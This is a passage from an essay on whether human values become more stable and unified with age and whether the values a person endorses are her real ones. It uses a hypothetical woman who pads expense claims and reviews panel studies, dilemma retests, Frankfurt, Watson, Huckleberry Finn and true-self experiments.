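| Her story | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Her memory | 8 | 7 | 4 |

A psychologist who only interviewed Ana could not tell the top row from the bottom one, because in both she tells the same story and sincerely remembers living up to it. Researchers need records that don't depend on her, such as receipts from the taxi company, from both before and after she first told the story. Without the earlier records, they couldn't tell whether the story improved her conduct or her conduct was already improving.

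An experiment would be a stronger test. Researchers could randomly assign some people to work on a life story in which honesty matters, perhaps through several conversations about how they became who they are, and others to conversations of equal length about something else. If the story only rationalizes behavior, the first group will describe themselves as more honest, but their records will be no better than the other group's. If working on the story makes people more honest, their records should improve, including in parts of life that the conversations didn't cover.

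The story also has to rule out some behaviour. "I stopped drinking" does, since one drink contradicts it, which may be why stories about sobriety seem to predict behaviour so well. Ana can much more easily go on believing "I am an honest person", because she can decide after rounding up a fare on an expense form that it doesn't count. Researchers could test her story by asking her in January what an honest person like her would never put on an expense form, then checking her forms in June.

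## Do values become more stable and consistent with age?

If self-image, the wish to be consistent, reflection and life stories gradually make a person's reactions more consistent, people should have more unified values at sixty than at sixteen. Researchers can check this by asking the same people the same questions years apart, or by comparing people of different ages. In *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife*, Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle (2014) contrast the "age stability" hypothesis, that adults largely keep their values, with the "situational influence" hypothesis, that new events continue to change them.

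### Keeping one's place

Long-term studies usually report rank-order stability. If Ana cares more about tradition than most of her friends at 20 and still does at 28, her answers strengthen the correlation between the two surveys.

*Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* measured 19 values over three years. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 270 young adults on ten broader values, three times at four-year intervals. The last column below assumes that scores follow bell curves.

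| Group | Time between surveys | Correlation | Chance that someone in the top half is still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late adolescents, least stable value (acting independently) | 3 years | 0.30 | 60% |
| Late adolescents, most stable value (obeying rules) | 3 years | 0.56 | 69% |
| Young adults, average of ten values | First 4 years | 0.69 | 74% |
| The same young adults | Next 4 years | 0.77 | 78% |

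Stability seems to grow from the late teens through the twenties, even though the adults had longer to change. The adolescents' figures may be lower partly because narrow values are usually measured with fewer questions, which makes their scores noisier. The rise among the adults is fairly small. With 270 people, chance could easily move a single correlation of 0.69 by about 0.06 in either direction, though an average over ten values would vary less.

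In the adolescent study, each person's ranking of the 19 values at the start correlated at 0.66 on average with their ranking three years later. Part of that correlation comes from preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as ranking kindness above power. When the researchers compared only how each person's ranking differed from the typical one, the correlation fell to 0.45.

Values do not always become more stable later in life. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed a national sample of 3,962 people aged 25 to 75 for three years. Their values were highly stable, except that the stability of women's conservation values (roughly tradition, conformity and security) peaked at age 50 and then declined. If values simply became more settled with age, these should have been more stable in women of 65 than in women of 50.

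Rank-order stability can also hide a change that everybody shares. *When Friends’ and Society’s Expectations Collide* (Bollich, Hill and colleagues, 2016) measured college students' moral decision-making in their first and final years. The students largely kept their positions relative to one another, but as a group they became more willing to help a friend at the expense of society's rules. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *People stay true to moral colors, studies find*, this included ignoring the law, and the change had little or no connection with the students' growing maturity. If every student had moved two points towards friends, the correlation between first-year and final-year scores would have been 1, even though every student's view would have changed.

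Whether a person's conduct becomes more consistent also depends on the direction of the change. A student who learns to bend the rules for friends treats friends and strangers more differently than she did at 18. She may have found a principle she can defend, like Ana's rule about people who trust her personally, but her conduct will probably become less uniform.

### Lasting changes and passing ones

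A person who gives a different answer four years later may have changed her mind, or she may have had a bad morning. The sociologists Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, found a way to tell these apart if people answer the same question three times. They compared two models:

active updating: answer now = last answer + new influences

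settled dispositions: answer now = personal baseline + passing influences

Suppose Ana rates a statement 6 in the first survey and 4 in the second. If she has updated, 4 is the best guess for the third survey. If she has a settled disposition, both answers are equally good evidence of her baseline, so the best guess is 5. Kiley and Vaisey combined the two models in one equation:

expected third answer = α + φβ × second answer + (1 − φ)β × first answer

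The weight on the more recent answer is φ (phi). It is 0.5 if people have settled dispositions and moves towards 1 if changes last. The number β (beta) measures how predictable people's answers are, and is 0 if they answer at random. If α is 0, β is 1 and φ is 0.9, Ana's expected third answer is 4.2.

Kiley and Vaisey applied this to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which interviewed panels of American adults three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. One question asked whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two surveys. If all of them were only wavering around a baseline, about 129 would have given the new answer again the third time. 147 did, so Kiley and Vaisey put the number who had changed for good at about 18, less than 1% of the sample.

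That figure is a little low. Everyone who changed for good should repeat the new answer, and so should half of the rest. If x people changed for good, then x + (257 − x)/2 = 147, so x is 37, or 1.6% of the sample. Their conclusion still holds, since even on this count about six in seven of the changes didn't last. This question also showed more updating than three-quarters of the others.

Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of lasting change for 75 of the 183 questions, and for most questions φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) introduces a second method, which uses each person's three answers instead of only predicting the last. Vaisey and Kiley applied it to each panel separately, giving 536 datasets. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of them and active updating in 16%, and the rest were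 inconclusive.

Most of these opinions must have settled before the surveys began, when the youngest participants were 18. On 14 questions, updating was more common among people aged 30 or younger. For some of these, including whether most people can be trusted, there was no sign of updating after 30. On eight others, such as whether ageing parents should live with their children, older people updated more. Many people don't have to think about that question until they are older.

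This counts against the idea that people keep consolidating their values throughout adulthood. If dissonance or reflection regularly changed adults' attitudes to fit the rest of their values, some of those changes should last, but few do. Kiley and Vaisey found more lasting change in public behaviour, such as going to church, socializing at a bar or belonging to a political party. They suggest that other people and institutions may support a lasting change better than a private wish for consistency does. For example, someone who joins a church makes friends who expect to see her on Sunday.

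Gay rights were an exception, as all six questions about them showed updating. This fits Kumar and May's best example of consistency reasoning. But leading politicians also changed their position in those years, and Kiley and Vaisey expected people to follow them. The surveys can't show whether people changed their views because they thought about a gay friend or because they listened to the president.

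The method cannot distinguish careless answers from passing changes, so careless answers push φ towards 0.5 and hide some real updating. It also misses shifts of the whole population in one direction, because α absorbs them. Most of the questions are about opinions, which may be less durable than values. Luttrell and Togans (2020), in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time*, note that attitudes hold up better against a direct challenge when people see them as moral.

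Four years may also be too short. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used six long-running panel studies and found that people change persistently over their lives. These changes are small compared with the stable differences between people, and depend partly on each person's earlier experiences. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the apparent disagreement to researchers asking whether people change rather than how much. The two sides are fairly close on how much people change.

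Kiley's dissertation, *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, also raises the question of whether people who look settled hold a durable opinion or make up an answer each time from a stock of considerations. Shard theory would predict the second. If a different subset of Ana's reactions to the word "honesty" came to mind in each survey, she would have a settled disposition in Kiley and Vaisey's sense without ever having joined the reactions together.

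### Answering the same dilemma a week later

A person may have good reasons to change her mind over a lifetime, as her circumstances change, but she has few over a week. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people six stories in which somebody could save five lives by sacrificing one, including the trolley and transplant cases. People rated from 1 to 7 whether the person should do it. They rated the same stories again about a week later, with the characters renamed, and 241 of them did so a third time.

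| | First to second week | Second to third week |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation for one story | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Ratings that changed at all | 49% | 43% |
| Ratings that switched sides | 14% | 12% |

Answers to the transplant story changed the least, with 8% switching sides in the first week. Answers changed the most on a story about diverting poisonous gas from five workers to one, with 20% switching. Nearly half of the participants never switched sides on any story that week, so the instability came from many people changing their minds on one or two stories each.

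Few people who changed a rating seem to have done so for a reason. Only about one in six of the changed ratings came from people who said they had reconsidered the story, alone or with someone else. Scores for open-minded thinking and cognitive reflection didn't predict who would change a rating. People who changed a rating in the first week were also more likely to change it again in the second, whereas someone who has found a good argument should keep the new rating. This last result is weaker than it looks, because it doesn't show that people went back to their first answer, as people with settled dispositions would.

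Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that people's agreement with general moral statements was about as stable as their judgments of strange dilemmas, so the strangeness of the stories doesn't seem to explain the instability. The weekly figures therefore give a baseline for longer studies. If 14% of judgments switch sides in a week for no reason, a study that found 20% switching over ten years would have found very little real change.

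Helzer and colleagues drew a more optimistic conclusion from similar data in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017). They asked 122 adults twice, at least eight days apart, to accept or reject the sacrifice in five dilemmas, and also found a correlation of 0.66. The match is partly a coincidence, because they correlated each person's average over the five dilemmas, which should be steadier than a rating of one story, but allowed only yes-or-no answers, which lose information.

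Their other two studies are more useful here because they tested consistency across contexts. In samples of 130 and 327 adults, each person made 32 judgments in eight contexts known to affect how willing people are to sacrifice one person to save several. The contexts affected people's answers, but those who were more willing than others in one context tended to be more willing in the rest. This is roughly what one would expect if a single disposition influenced all the judgments. But that disposition concerns saving lives in stories, and no one has shown that it would make Ana behave similarly when she claims expenses and when she talks to her sister.

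The COVID-19 pandemic was a kind of natural test of how stable this disposition is, because public messages told people for months to accept hardship in order to save lives. *Moral Decision-Making During COVID-19* found that people were on average no more willing to sacrifice one for many in April or September 2020 than before, although individuals varied. An experiment can shift preferences more easily. In *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025), participants learned unfamiliar moral rules from corrections to their decisions, and their preferences moved towards those rules. These newly learned preferences may not last long once the corrections stop.

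### Between family, school and work

None of these studies shows whether people's values become more consistent with age across the different parts of their lives. In 2012 Ella Daniel and colleagues studied this in nearly 3,500 adolescents in Israel and Germany, in two age groups averaging about 11 and 17. Participants rated how important various values were to them as family members, as students and as members of their country. The older group's ratings differed more between these three roles than the younger group's.

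On this evidence, values become less consistent across situations during adolescence. The values of immigrants from the former Soviet Union also differed more between settings than those of other adolescents, especially if the immigrants had been born abroad. That makes sense if people learn values separately in each setting, because a child whose parents and teachers want different things needs one set of values at home and another at school.

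Tobias Krettenauer, Lourdes Murua and Fanli Jia extended the question to adults in 2016. They asked 252 people aged 14 to 65 how much various moral qualities mattered to their sense of themselves in the family, at school or work, and in the community. Their answers varied most between these settings at around age 25 and less among older people. Older people also had a stronger moral identity on average.

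This is the best evidence for consolidation in any study of age. The timing also fits the theory, since people in their mid-twenties have often just entered a workplace and may need years to apply what they learned at home to their work. If Ana follows the pattern, her values at home and at work are most likely to differ in her twenties, and the gap will have narrowed by 55.

But the study compared different people at one time. A 60-year-old in 2016 grew up in the 1960s, perhaps among neighbours, teachers and employers who agreed with one another more than they do now, and might have had the same values at home and at work all along. A questionnaire also limits how high people can answer. Suppose Ana rates the importance of honesty, on a hypothetical scale from 1 to 7, as 6 in the family and 4 at work. Thirty years later she would answer 9 and 7 if the scale allowed it. She has to answer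 7 and 7, so the two-point gap disappears although she feels it as strongly as before. The older people scored higher on average, so this may explain some of the apparent convergence. They may also have repeated one familiar description of themselves for every setting.

### A sharper pattern

Coherence seems to begin early. Anna Döring, Jan Cieciuch and their colleagues designed a questionnaire for children aged about 7 to 11 that used pictures instead of sentences. The children's answers already showed the main oppositions in Schwartz's circle, between caring for others and getting ahead, and between novelty and tradition.

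The pattern becomes clearer in adolescence. *Value development during adolescence* followed 520 Jewish and Arab adolescents in Israel through four yearly surveys, starting when they were nearly 14 on average. Their values increased in both internal coherence and rank-order stability. Among the older adolescents whose 19 values researchers tracked over three years, changes also followed the circle, and compatible values tended to move together. A teenager who starts to care more about power, for example, will probably come to care a little less about equality.

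In adolescence, then, values become more unified in two senses, stability and coherence, over roughly the same years in which Daniel and colleagues found them becoming less consistent across situations. For example, a 17-year-old can have one well-organized set of values for her family and another for her school.

Some of the growing coherence could come from children answering more accurately as they get older, because misread questions and boredom add noise that blurs the pattern. A neat circle is also weak evidence of whether Ana's views on ham fit her views on dogs. To test that, researchers have to compare people's judgments about similar cases. In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 adults judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases and then judged them again. In the first round, people rated the two cases differently in 62% of the pairs. In the second, their inconsistency fell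 by 23% on average if they saw the cases one at a time and by 38% if they saw each pair together. Asking people directly whether their first answers were consistent increased the reduction to 48%, but the further gain could have been due to chance.

So people can become more coherent within minutes. But in everyday life, people rarely encounter two similar cases side by side. Ana, for example, hears about the neighbour's dog in March and buys ham in June. Even when both cases appeared on one screen, about a third of the inconsistent pairs didn't become any more consistent.

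### Other reasons why values might settle

If adults' values do become more stable after adolescence, consolidation is only one possible cause. Genes are another, but they don't explain the increase very well, at least for personality. In 2014 Daniel Briley and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 24 long-term studies of twins and other siblings, covering about 21,000 pairs. They found that genes contributed a similar amount to stability at every age, while the environment's contribution grew from almost nothing in early childhood to a moderate amount in adulthood. Values might differ, though they look much like personality traits in twin studies.

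A growing contribution from the environment could reflect consolidation or simply a steadier life. By 45 many people have kept the same partner, job and friends for years, so they meet the same triggers every week and fewer new situations. A 20-year-old starting her first job has to learn how to treat a boss and customers, while a 50-year-old already has habits for both. The older woman's reactions would stop changing even if they were unrelated to one another. *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024) describes a third account, offered by sociologists who favour settled dispositions, in which people go through "sensitive windows" early in life, when family and friends leave a lasting mark, and are much harder to change after that.

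Changes in measurement error could make values look increasingly stable even if their real stability stayed the same. Suppose people's real positions correlate at 0.90 over any four years, whatever their age. If 77% of the variation in questionnaire scores reflects real differences between people, the observed correlation will be 0.90 × 0.77, or 0.69. If people answer more carefully a few years later and that share rises to 86%, the observed correlation will be 0.77. These are the two correlations that Vecchione and colleagues found.

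Each explanation has its own consequences for someone like Ana, who moves to a new city and a new employer at 50:

| Why her values had become stable | Her values after the move | Gap between her honesty at home and at work |
|---|---|---|
| She joined them together | Mostly hold | Had already narrowed |
| Her genes | Mostly hold | No reason to narrow |
| Her surroundings stayed the same | Shift | No reason to narrow |
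| She had stopped meeting new situations | Shift where the new job is unfamiliar | No reason to narrow |
| She only answered questionnaires more carefully | Change as much as they ever did | No reason to narrow, though surveys measure it better |

There is already some evidence for the middle column. Lersch cites a growing body of research finding that people's attitudes and values change after major life transitions, which suggests that steady surroundings partly explain why values stay stable. For the last column, researchers would have to ask the same people about home and work separately, several times over decades. Krettenauer and colleagues asked about both but only once, and long-running panel studies mostly measure people's general views.

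## Are the values a person endorses their real values?

Even if Ana's values hardly change between 30 and 60, we can still ask which of them are really hers. When she rounds up a taxi fare, she acts on her desire for the extra $8 even though she also wants to be honest. Afterwards she may say that this isn't who she is. Some philosophers would agree, because they think a person's own values are the ones she endorses, meaning that after thinking it over, she approves of having them and acting on them.

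People who ask about Ana's real values may want to know which value causes her behaviour, which value she stands behind, or which value should count when others judge her or try to help her. These questions can have different answers, and the philosophers' examples don't always distinguish them.

### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of endorsement in a 1971 essay, which Gary Watson reprinted in *Free Will* (1982) alongside his own objection to it. Animals and people both have first-order desires, which are desires to do or not do something. Frankfurt thought only people also have second-order desires, which are desires about which desires to have. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for a drug so that he can understand his patients, without wanting to take the drug. Frankfurt was more interested in what he called second-order volitions,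 in which a person wants a particular desire to move her to act.

He illustrated this with three addicts, who all have the same craving and all give in to it:

- The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. Frankfurt says he can truthfully claim that the craving moves him against his will.
- The willing addict is delighted to be addicted. If the craving faded, he would try to bring it back.
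- The wanton addict has no view about which of his desires should win. He may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he never asks whether he wants to be someone who wants it.

Ana could resemble any of them, although she could stop padding her claims more easily than an addict could quit a drug. If she is ashamed of wanting the $8, she is like the unwilling addict. If she enjoys cheating the company and would be sorry to lose the urge, she is like the willing one. If she has never thought about it, she is a wanton, at least in this respect, and Frankfurt accepts that adults sometimes act wantonly.

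Shard theory leaves open whether a person cares which of her heuristics prevail. Someone who had many context-bound heuristics, and no opinion about which of them should prevail, would be what Frankfurt calls a wanton, however well she planned. Once she has such opinions, she has a standard for judging her reactions. It needn't be a moral standard, since Frankfurt says that people can form second-order volitions capriciously. It also needn't be the same everywhere. Ana could want honesty to prevail at home and thrift to prevail at the office.

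### Is a higher desire just one more desire?

Watson objected in 1975 that second-order volitions are themselves only desires. Adding one to a conflict increases the number of desires competing, but doesn't explain why the new one should speak for the person. Ana's case could go like this:

1. She wants to claim $30 for a $22 fare.
2. She wants not to act on that desire.
3. She suspects that her scruples are only her father's nagging, and wants to stop being ruled by them.
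4. She suspects that this suspicion is a convenient excuse, and wants not to act on it either.

Steps 2 and 4 favour honesty and step 3 favours the money, so the answer depends on where she stops. Frankfurt had already replied that a person can stop without being arbitrary if she commits herself decisively to a desire, because she has then decided that no further questions remain. Watson thought this was still arbitrary. If the decision makes a desire her own, the hierarchy of desires doesn't explain why it is hers.

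Watson instead distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good about doing so. Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that she would describe, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as part of a good and defensible life. Ana usually asks whether it would be right to claim $30, rather than which of her desires should move her, and if she thinks it wouldn't be right, she will also want her honesty to win. Watson adds that if a supposed value never inclined a person to act, we would have reason to deny that she held it.

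Why should Ana's judgments be any more her own than her desires? Watson answers that she can reject some of her values only from the standpoint of others, so she can't step back from all of them at once. She therefore needs some standpoint, but she may have more than one. Watson admits that there may be conflicts she can't resolve, and suspects that, if the split is severe enough, "to have more than one standpoint is to have none". His test therefore works best for people whose values are already fairly unified. If Ana judges by one set of principles as a sister and by another as an employee, she can sincerely endorse both, and the test won't identify which set is hers.

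Philosophers have proposed several other ways to stop the regress:

| Proposal | What makes a desire Ana's own | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, wholeheartedness | She is committed to it without reservation | She may have no reservations because she has never looked for any |
| Michael Bratman, lasting policies | She has a settled policy of treating it as a reason when she decides what to do | She may have drifted into the policy |
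| David Lewis, idealized valuing | She desires to desire it, and would still do so after imagining fully what it is like | Nobody can carry out the test |

In 1987 Frankfurt compared decisive commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column twice can stop because she is confident that a third check would give the same answer, not because she is tired. He later described wholeheartedness as a kind of satisfaction, in which a person has no urge to change how she is. This stops the regress more easily, because being satisfied doesn't require another desire. But Ana could be satisfied with padding her claims.

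Bratman's proposal fits the idea of consolidation better than the other proposals do. A policy covers many occasions and lets a person plan around what she will do next month. If Ana adopts a policy of never treating "everybody does it" as a reason, she can hold herself to it next year and apply it to her tax return as well as her expenses. On Bratman's view, the policy represents where she stands because it connects her decisions over time, not because it ranks higher than her other desires. But a policy can be narrow. "Never lie to my sister" would connect Ana's decisions over time without affecting her work.

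Lewis proposed in 1989 that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that something is a value if people like us would value it under ideal conditions, meaning after imagining it as fully as possible. Meeting those conditions would correct some of Ana's errors, since she has never pictured how pigs live. But if ideal reflection can reach more than one conclusion, as the models of reflective equilibrium suggest, it may not give her a single answer.

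### Acting well against one's principles

All of these theories give some authority to what a person approves of. Philosophers who doubt this often cite Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who travels down the Mississippi with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping Jim escape means stealing from Jim's owner. His conscience troubles him, and he sets out to turn Jim in, but when two men ask about his raft, he lies to protect Jim. Afterward he feels guilty. Later he writes a letter revealing where Jim is but tears it up, believing he will go to hell for it.

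In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), Bennett treats Huck's case as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, and is glad that sympathy wins. He contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps. On Bennett's reading, Himmler felt some sympathy for the victims but thought he had a duty to overcome it. This kind of self-command seems admirable on endorsement theories, but it made Himmler worse.

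Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) go further in *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self*. They think Huck deserves praise even though he doesn't endorse what he did. Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgment akrasia, and Arpaly and Schroeder call Huck's case inverse akrasia because the act he judges wrong is right. In their view, what matters is how well a motive is integrated into the whole person, which depends on how deep it runs and how little it conflicts with the person's other deep beliefs and desires. Huck's kindness towards Jim could be well integrated in this sense, and the morality he learned might be much less so.

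Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel undermines the lessons that Bennett and Arpaly draw from it, especially given the book's ending. There, Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's elaborate scheme to free Jim from a hut, which puts Jim through weeks of needless misery. It would be odd for a deep concern for Jim to weaken so easily when Tom is around. Huck's concern may be closer to a reaction that depends on being alone with Jim on a raft, and shard theory would predict that such a reaction weakens in different company.

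Huck Finn lies out of sympathy for Jim, and most readers think that sympathy should count in his favour, but he still endorses the rule against stealing. A defender of endorsement can accept all this and say that Huck is better than his values. The example refutes the claim that a person deserves credit only for acting on values she endorses, but it leaves open whether those are her real values.

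### Where endorsements come from

Huck's conscience came from a society that held slaves, which raises the more general problem that other people can shape what a person endorses. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the example of a hypnotist who implants a second-order desire, which would hardly be the person's own even though it is of the right order. Watson makes a similar point about the citizens of *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition them from birth to want the lives they have. He admits in a footnote that his own theory has the same difficulty, since people could also be conditioned to judge that such a life is good.

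Less extreme cases are more common. In 1973 the philosopher Thomas Hill described a wife who always defers to her husband and believes this is a woman's proper role. She endorses her deference wholeheartedly and may have settled policies that express it. If people around her have taught her since childhood that her own wishes matter less, her endorsement is poor evidence that this life suits her.

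We can't dismiss every value a person was taught, because that would rule out Ana's honesty too. John Christman suggested in 1991 asking whether a person would have resisted acquiring a desire if she had paid attention to the process. Ana would probably accept that she learned honesty after losing a parent's trust. She might be less happy to learn that she came to approve of padding because her first manager praised people who "knew how to claim". The test is useful for partial influences, but a thorough enough upbringing could also shape what a person would resist.

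People also mislead themselves. Watson requires that a person judge in a "non-self-deceptive moment", but people can't easily tell when they are in one. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) raises a related difficulty. It points out that a person can be alienated from her beliefs as well as her desires, and that it isn't promising to say a belief is her own if she wants to have it. Ana would like to believe that everybody pads their claims, which gives her a reason to be suspicious of the belief.

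John Doris, who argued against general character traits, pressed these doubts in a 2015 book. He thinks that people's actions often have causes they wouldn't accept as reasons. For example, candidates gain a few votes from being listed first on the ballot, but nobody would accept that as a reason to vote for them. If Ana can't tell which of her actions have causes like this, she can't reliably work out what she values by reflecting alone. Doris still thinks that people have values, that their behaviour can express those values even when their explanations are wrong, and that they find out what they value partly by talking to others.

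Self-knowledge may also feel weaker when it is most needed. In experiments published in 2016, people who thought about immoral behaviour felt they knew themselves less well. Someone who has just done something wrong may therefore be quicker to say that she wasn't being herself than to count the act as evidence of what she is like.

### A person's deepest cares

Chandra Sripada proposed in 2016 that a person's real self consists of what she cares about, whether or not she approves of it. Caring about something roughly means being motivated to promote it for its own sake, feeling joy or distress when it does well or badly, tending to see it as good, and being committed to continuing to care. A passing craving has few of these features. Ana might be relieved if her craving for chocolate disappeared overnight, but she would have lost something if she woke up indifferent to her sister.

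*Inverse enkrasia and the real self* groups Sripada and Doris with Arpaly and Schroeder as critics of the older theories, which identify the real self with the motives a person consciously endorses. The critics' theories better explain cases like Huck's and those of young children, who care about things long before they have opinions about their desires. They also rely less on self-knowledge. A friend who watches what makes Ana anxious, proud or angry over ten years might know better than she does what she cares about.

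The same paper also argues against the newer theories, and reversing Huck's case shows one reason to doubt them. Suppose Huck had forced himself to hand Jim over, out of duty and against his sympathy. If his real self is his sympathy, this betrayal isn't really his, and it becomes harder to blame him for it. Yet he would have made a deliberate effort to do what he thought was right. Most people would want to hold someone responsible for carrying out a cruel principle by an effort of will.

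Researchers also can't easily measure how deeply a person cares about something without already knowing which cares are the real ones. Ana might feel more distress over a lost $8 than over a false claim. We could say that she cares more deeply about money, or that she has trained herself not to look at the claim. Researchers would need to decide in advance which feelings, in which situations, count as evidence.

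### Observers find the good self

Philosophers defend both kinds of theory with intuitions about cases. Most readers feel that the unwilling addict's real self is the part that wants to stop, which supports Frankfurt, and that Huck's real self is the kind part, which supports Frankfurt's critics. Psychologists have since found a simpler rule that predicts both reactions.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) asked people to read about someone who had changed and say whether the change came from the person's "true self", the deepest and most essential part of who they are. People were more likely to say it did when the change was for the better. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the experiments with 803 Americans. Each participant read about four good changes, four bad ones and four neutral ones, such as coming to prefer cats to dogs.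 They attributed 68% of the good changes to the true self, 54% of the bad ones and 36% of the neutral ones.

The pattern wasn't the same in every story. These are the shares of participants who chose the true self in four of the eight moral stories, calculated from the counts that Lee and Feldman report:

| Story | Changed for the better | Changed for the worse |
|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 79% | 50% |
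| Alcoholic | 65% | 35% |
| Romantic partner | 63% | 68% |
| Boss | 44% | 59% |

Lee and Feldman mention only the romantic partner story as an exception, but their counts for the boss story clearly went the other way. People may think bosses improve their manners because somebody tells them to. Good changes scored higher in all eight stories on a different question, which asked how true the person was to their deepest self after changing.

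The political experiment is more troubling for anyone who relies on intuition. Participants read about people who had moved towards liberal values (for example, from sexist to egalitarian) or towards conservative ones (for example, from atheist to religious). They rated on a nine-point scale whether something deep within the person had always been calling them to change. Liberals gave liberal changes an average of 6.11 and conservative changes 4.89, while conservatives gave liberal changes 5.57 and conservative changes 6.63. Both groups read the same stories, so they can't both be right about who these people really were.

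Joshua Knobe, one of the original experimenters, had earlier discussed a real case of this kind. Mark Pierpont was a Christian who preached that people could overcome homosexuality while he was attracted to men. According to The Dish's *The True Self* (2011), Knobe suggested that people would locate Pierpont's true self in his desires or in his beliefs depending on which life they thought valuable. The writer Noah Millman replied that, from Pierpont's own perspective, the real him was probably the one in conflict. Most theories of the real self have trouble accommodating that answer because they identify the real self with only one side of the conflict.

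Strohminger, Knobe and Newman reviewed this research in 2017. In Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, an online discussion, some participants suggested that self-flattery or something like it might explain the findings. The reply was that people are just as generous about the true selves of others. Lee and Feldman's participants were nearly as generous to others as to themselves. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated their own true self 83 for being morally good and 15 for being bad, and the average person's 72 and 27.

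### How much can intuitions show?

Most readers approve of the desire that the unwilling addict endorses, but in Huck's case they approve of one he doesn't endorse. If readers assume that a person's real self is whatever they think is good in that person, they will see the endorsed desire as the real one for the addict and the unendorsed desire as the real one for Huck, and neither reaction is evidence of whether endorsement matters.

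Knobe and Erica Roedder tested a case much like Huck's in 2009. They described a man in a racist culture who believes that he should favour his own race, but feels guilty when he harms others and sometimes acts on the guilt. Participants tended to say that he valued racial equality. When the man instead believed in equality but felt pulled towards favouring his own race, they were less willing to say that he valued what he felt pulled towards. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe argue in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (2014) that people's belief in a good true self explains this and similar patterns in judgments about happiness, weakness of will and praise.

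People's intuitions about the true self still have some value as evidence. People attributed just over half of the bad changes to the true self, so they don't decide by goodness alone. Someone could also argue that kind motives run deeper than cruel ones in most people, but showing this would require studying how people behave, and it couldn't explain why liberals and conservatives disagree. A fairer test of endorsement would use conflicts in which observers have no moral stake, such as that of a woman who wants to practise the cello but keeps doing crosswords. If observers still identified her real self with the side she endorses, their moral views couldn't explain the result.

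The result also affects how we should interpret Ana's remark about the taxi fare. Almost everybody thinks they are good deep down, so nearly anyone would say, as she does, that padding claims isn't who they are.

### Do people want to be more moral?

If people's second-order desires pulled their conduct towards their values, we would expect many people to want to be more honest or more compassionate. Sun and Goodwin (2020), in *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, had 800 people rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one. They also asked 958 others who knew these participants well the same questions about them.

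Sun and Goodwin found that people wanted to change moral traits, such as honesty, compassion and fairness, less than traits such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness, and that their acquaintances wanted the same for them. This held after controlling for how people already rated on each trait, so it isn't only because most people think they are already honest enough. A general reluctance to change doesn't explain it either, since Reynolds (2020), in a report for the British Psychological Society, mentions an earlier finding that 78% of people wanted more of at least one of the five broad personality traits.

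People who report little desire to change their morals may be satisfied with them, which is close to what Frankfurt meant by wholeheartedness, or they may give them little thought, which is closer to what he called being wanton. Sun and Goodwin's question can't distinguish the two, because someone content with her honesty and someone who never thinks about it would give similar answers. Either way, Ana is more likely to be trying to worry less than to lie less.

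Sun, Wilt and colleagues (2023) had 1,818 people describe one change that would make them more moral. They most often wanted to be more compassionate, and they mentioned doing more good more often than doing less harm. Whether they thought the change would improve their own well-being best predicted how motivated they were to make it. Ana might therefore decide to visit her grandmother more often, which she would enjoy, but leave her expense claims as they are. According to London Business School, research has found that people want others to be good but don't seem very interested in becoming better themselves.

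### Three questions about Ana

| Question | What would help to answer it | A possible answer about her expenses |
|---|---|---|
| Which value causes her behaviour? | Records of what she does, and experiments that change one motive at a time | Wanting the money, and wanting to be finished with the form |
| Which value does she stand behind? | What she says in a calm moment, and what she does to help it win | Honesty |
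| Which value should count? | An argument about what the answer is for | It depends on who is asking |

Ana's approval is evidence for the top row only if it affects what she does. If she sincerely condemns padding but pads as much as a colleague who doesn't condemn it, her condemnation has had no detectable effect on her claims, though it might still explain why she feels bad afterwards.

For the middle row, Ana's actions can help distinguish endorsement from a pleasant description of herself. Frankfurt's willing addict would take steps to keep his craving, and we can check whether Ana takes steps against her temptation. Suppose her company offers a payment card that reports taxi fares automatically. If she signs up because she doesn't trust herself with the form, she is making some effort to be honest. If she finds reasons to keep filling in the form by hand, we should take her regrets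 less seriously. Neither choice is conclusive, since she might, for example, want the card only to save time.

The bottom row is a moral question, which no record of Ana's behaviour can settle. Her employer is entitled to the $8 whichever desire is really hers. A friend who wants to help her live as she would like should probably give more weight to what she endorses, unless he has reason to think that somebody bullied her into endorsing it. What she endorses hardly matters to whether the pigs she eats deserve better, because they suffer the same amount either way.

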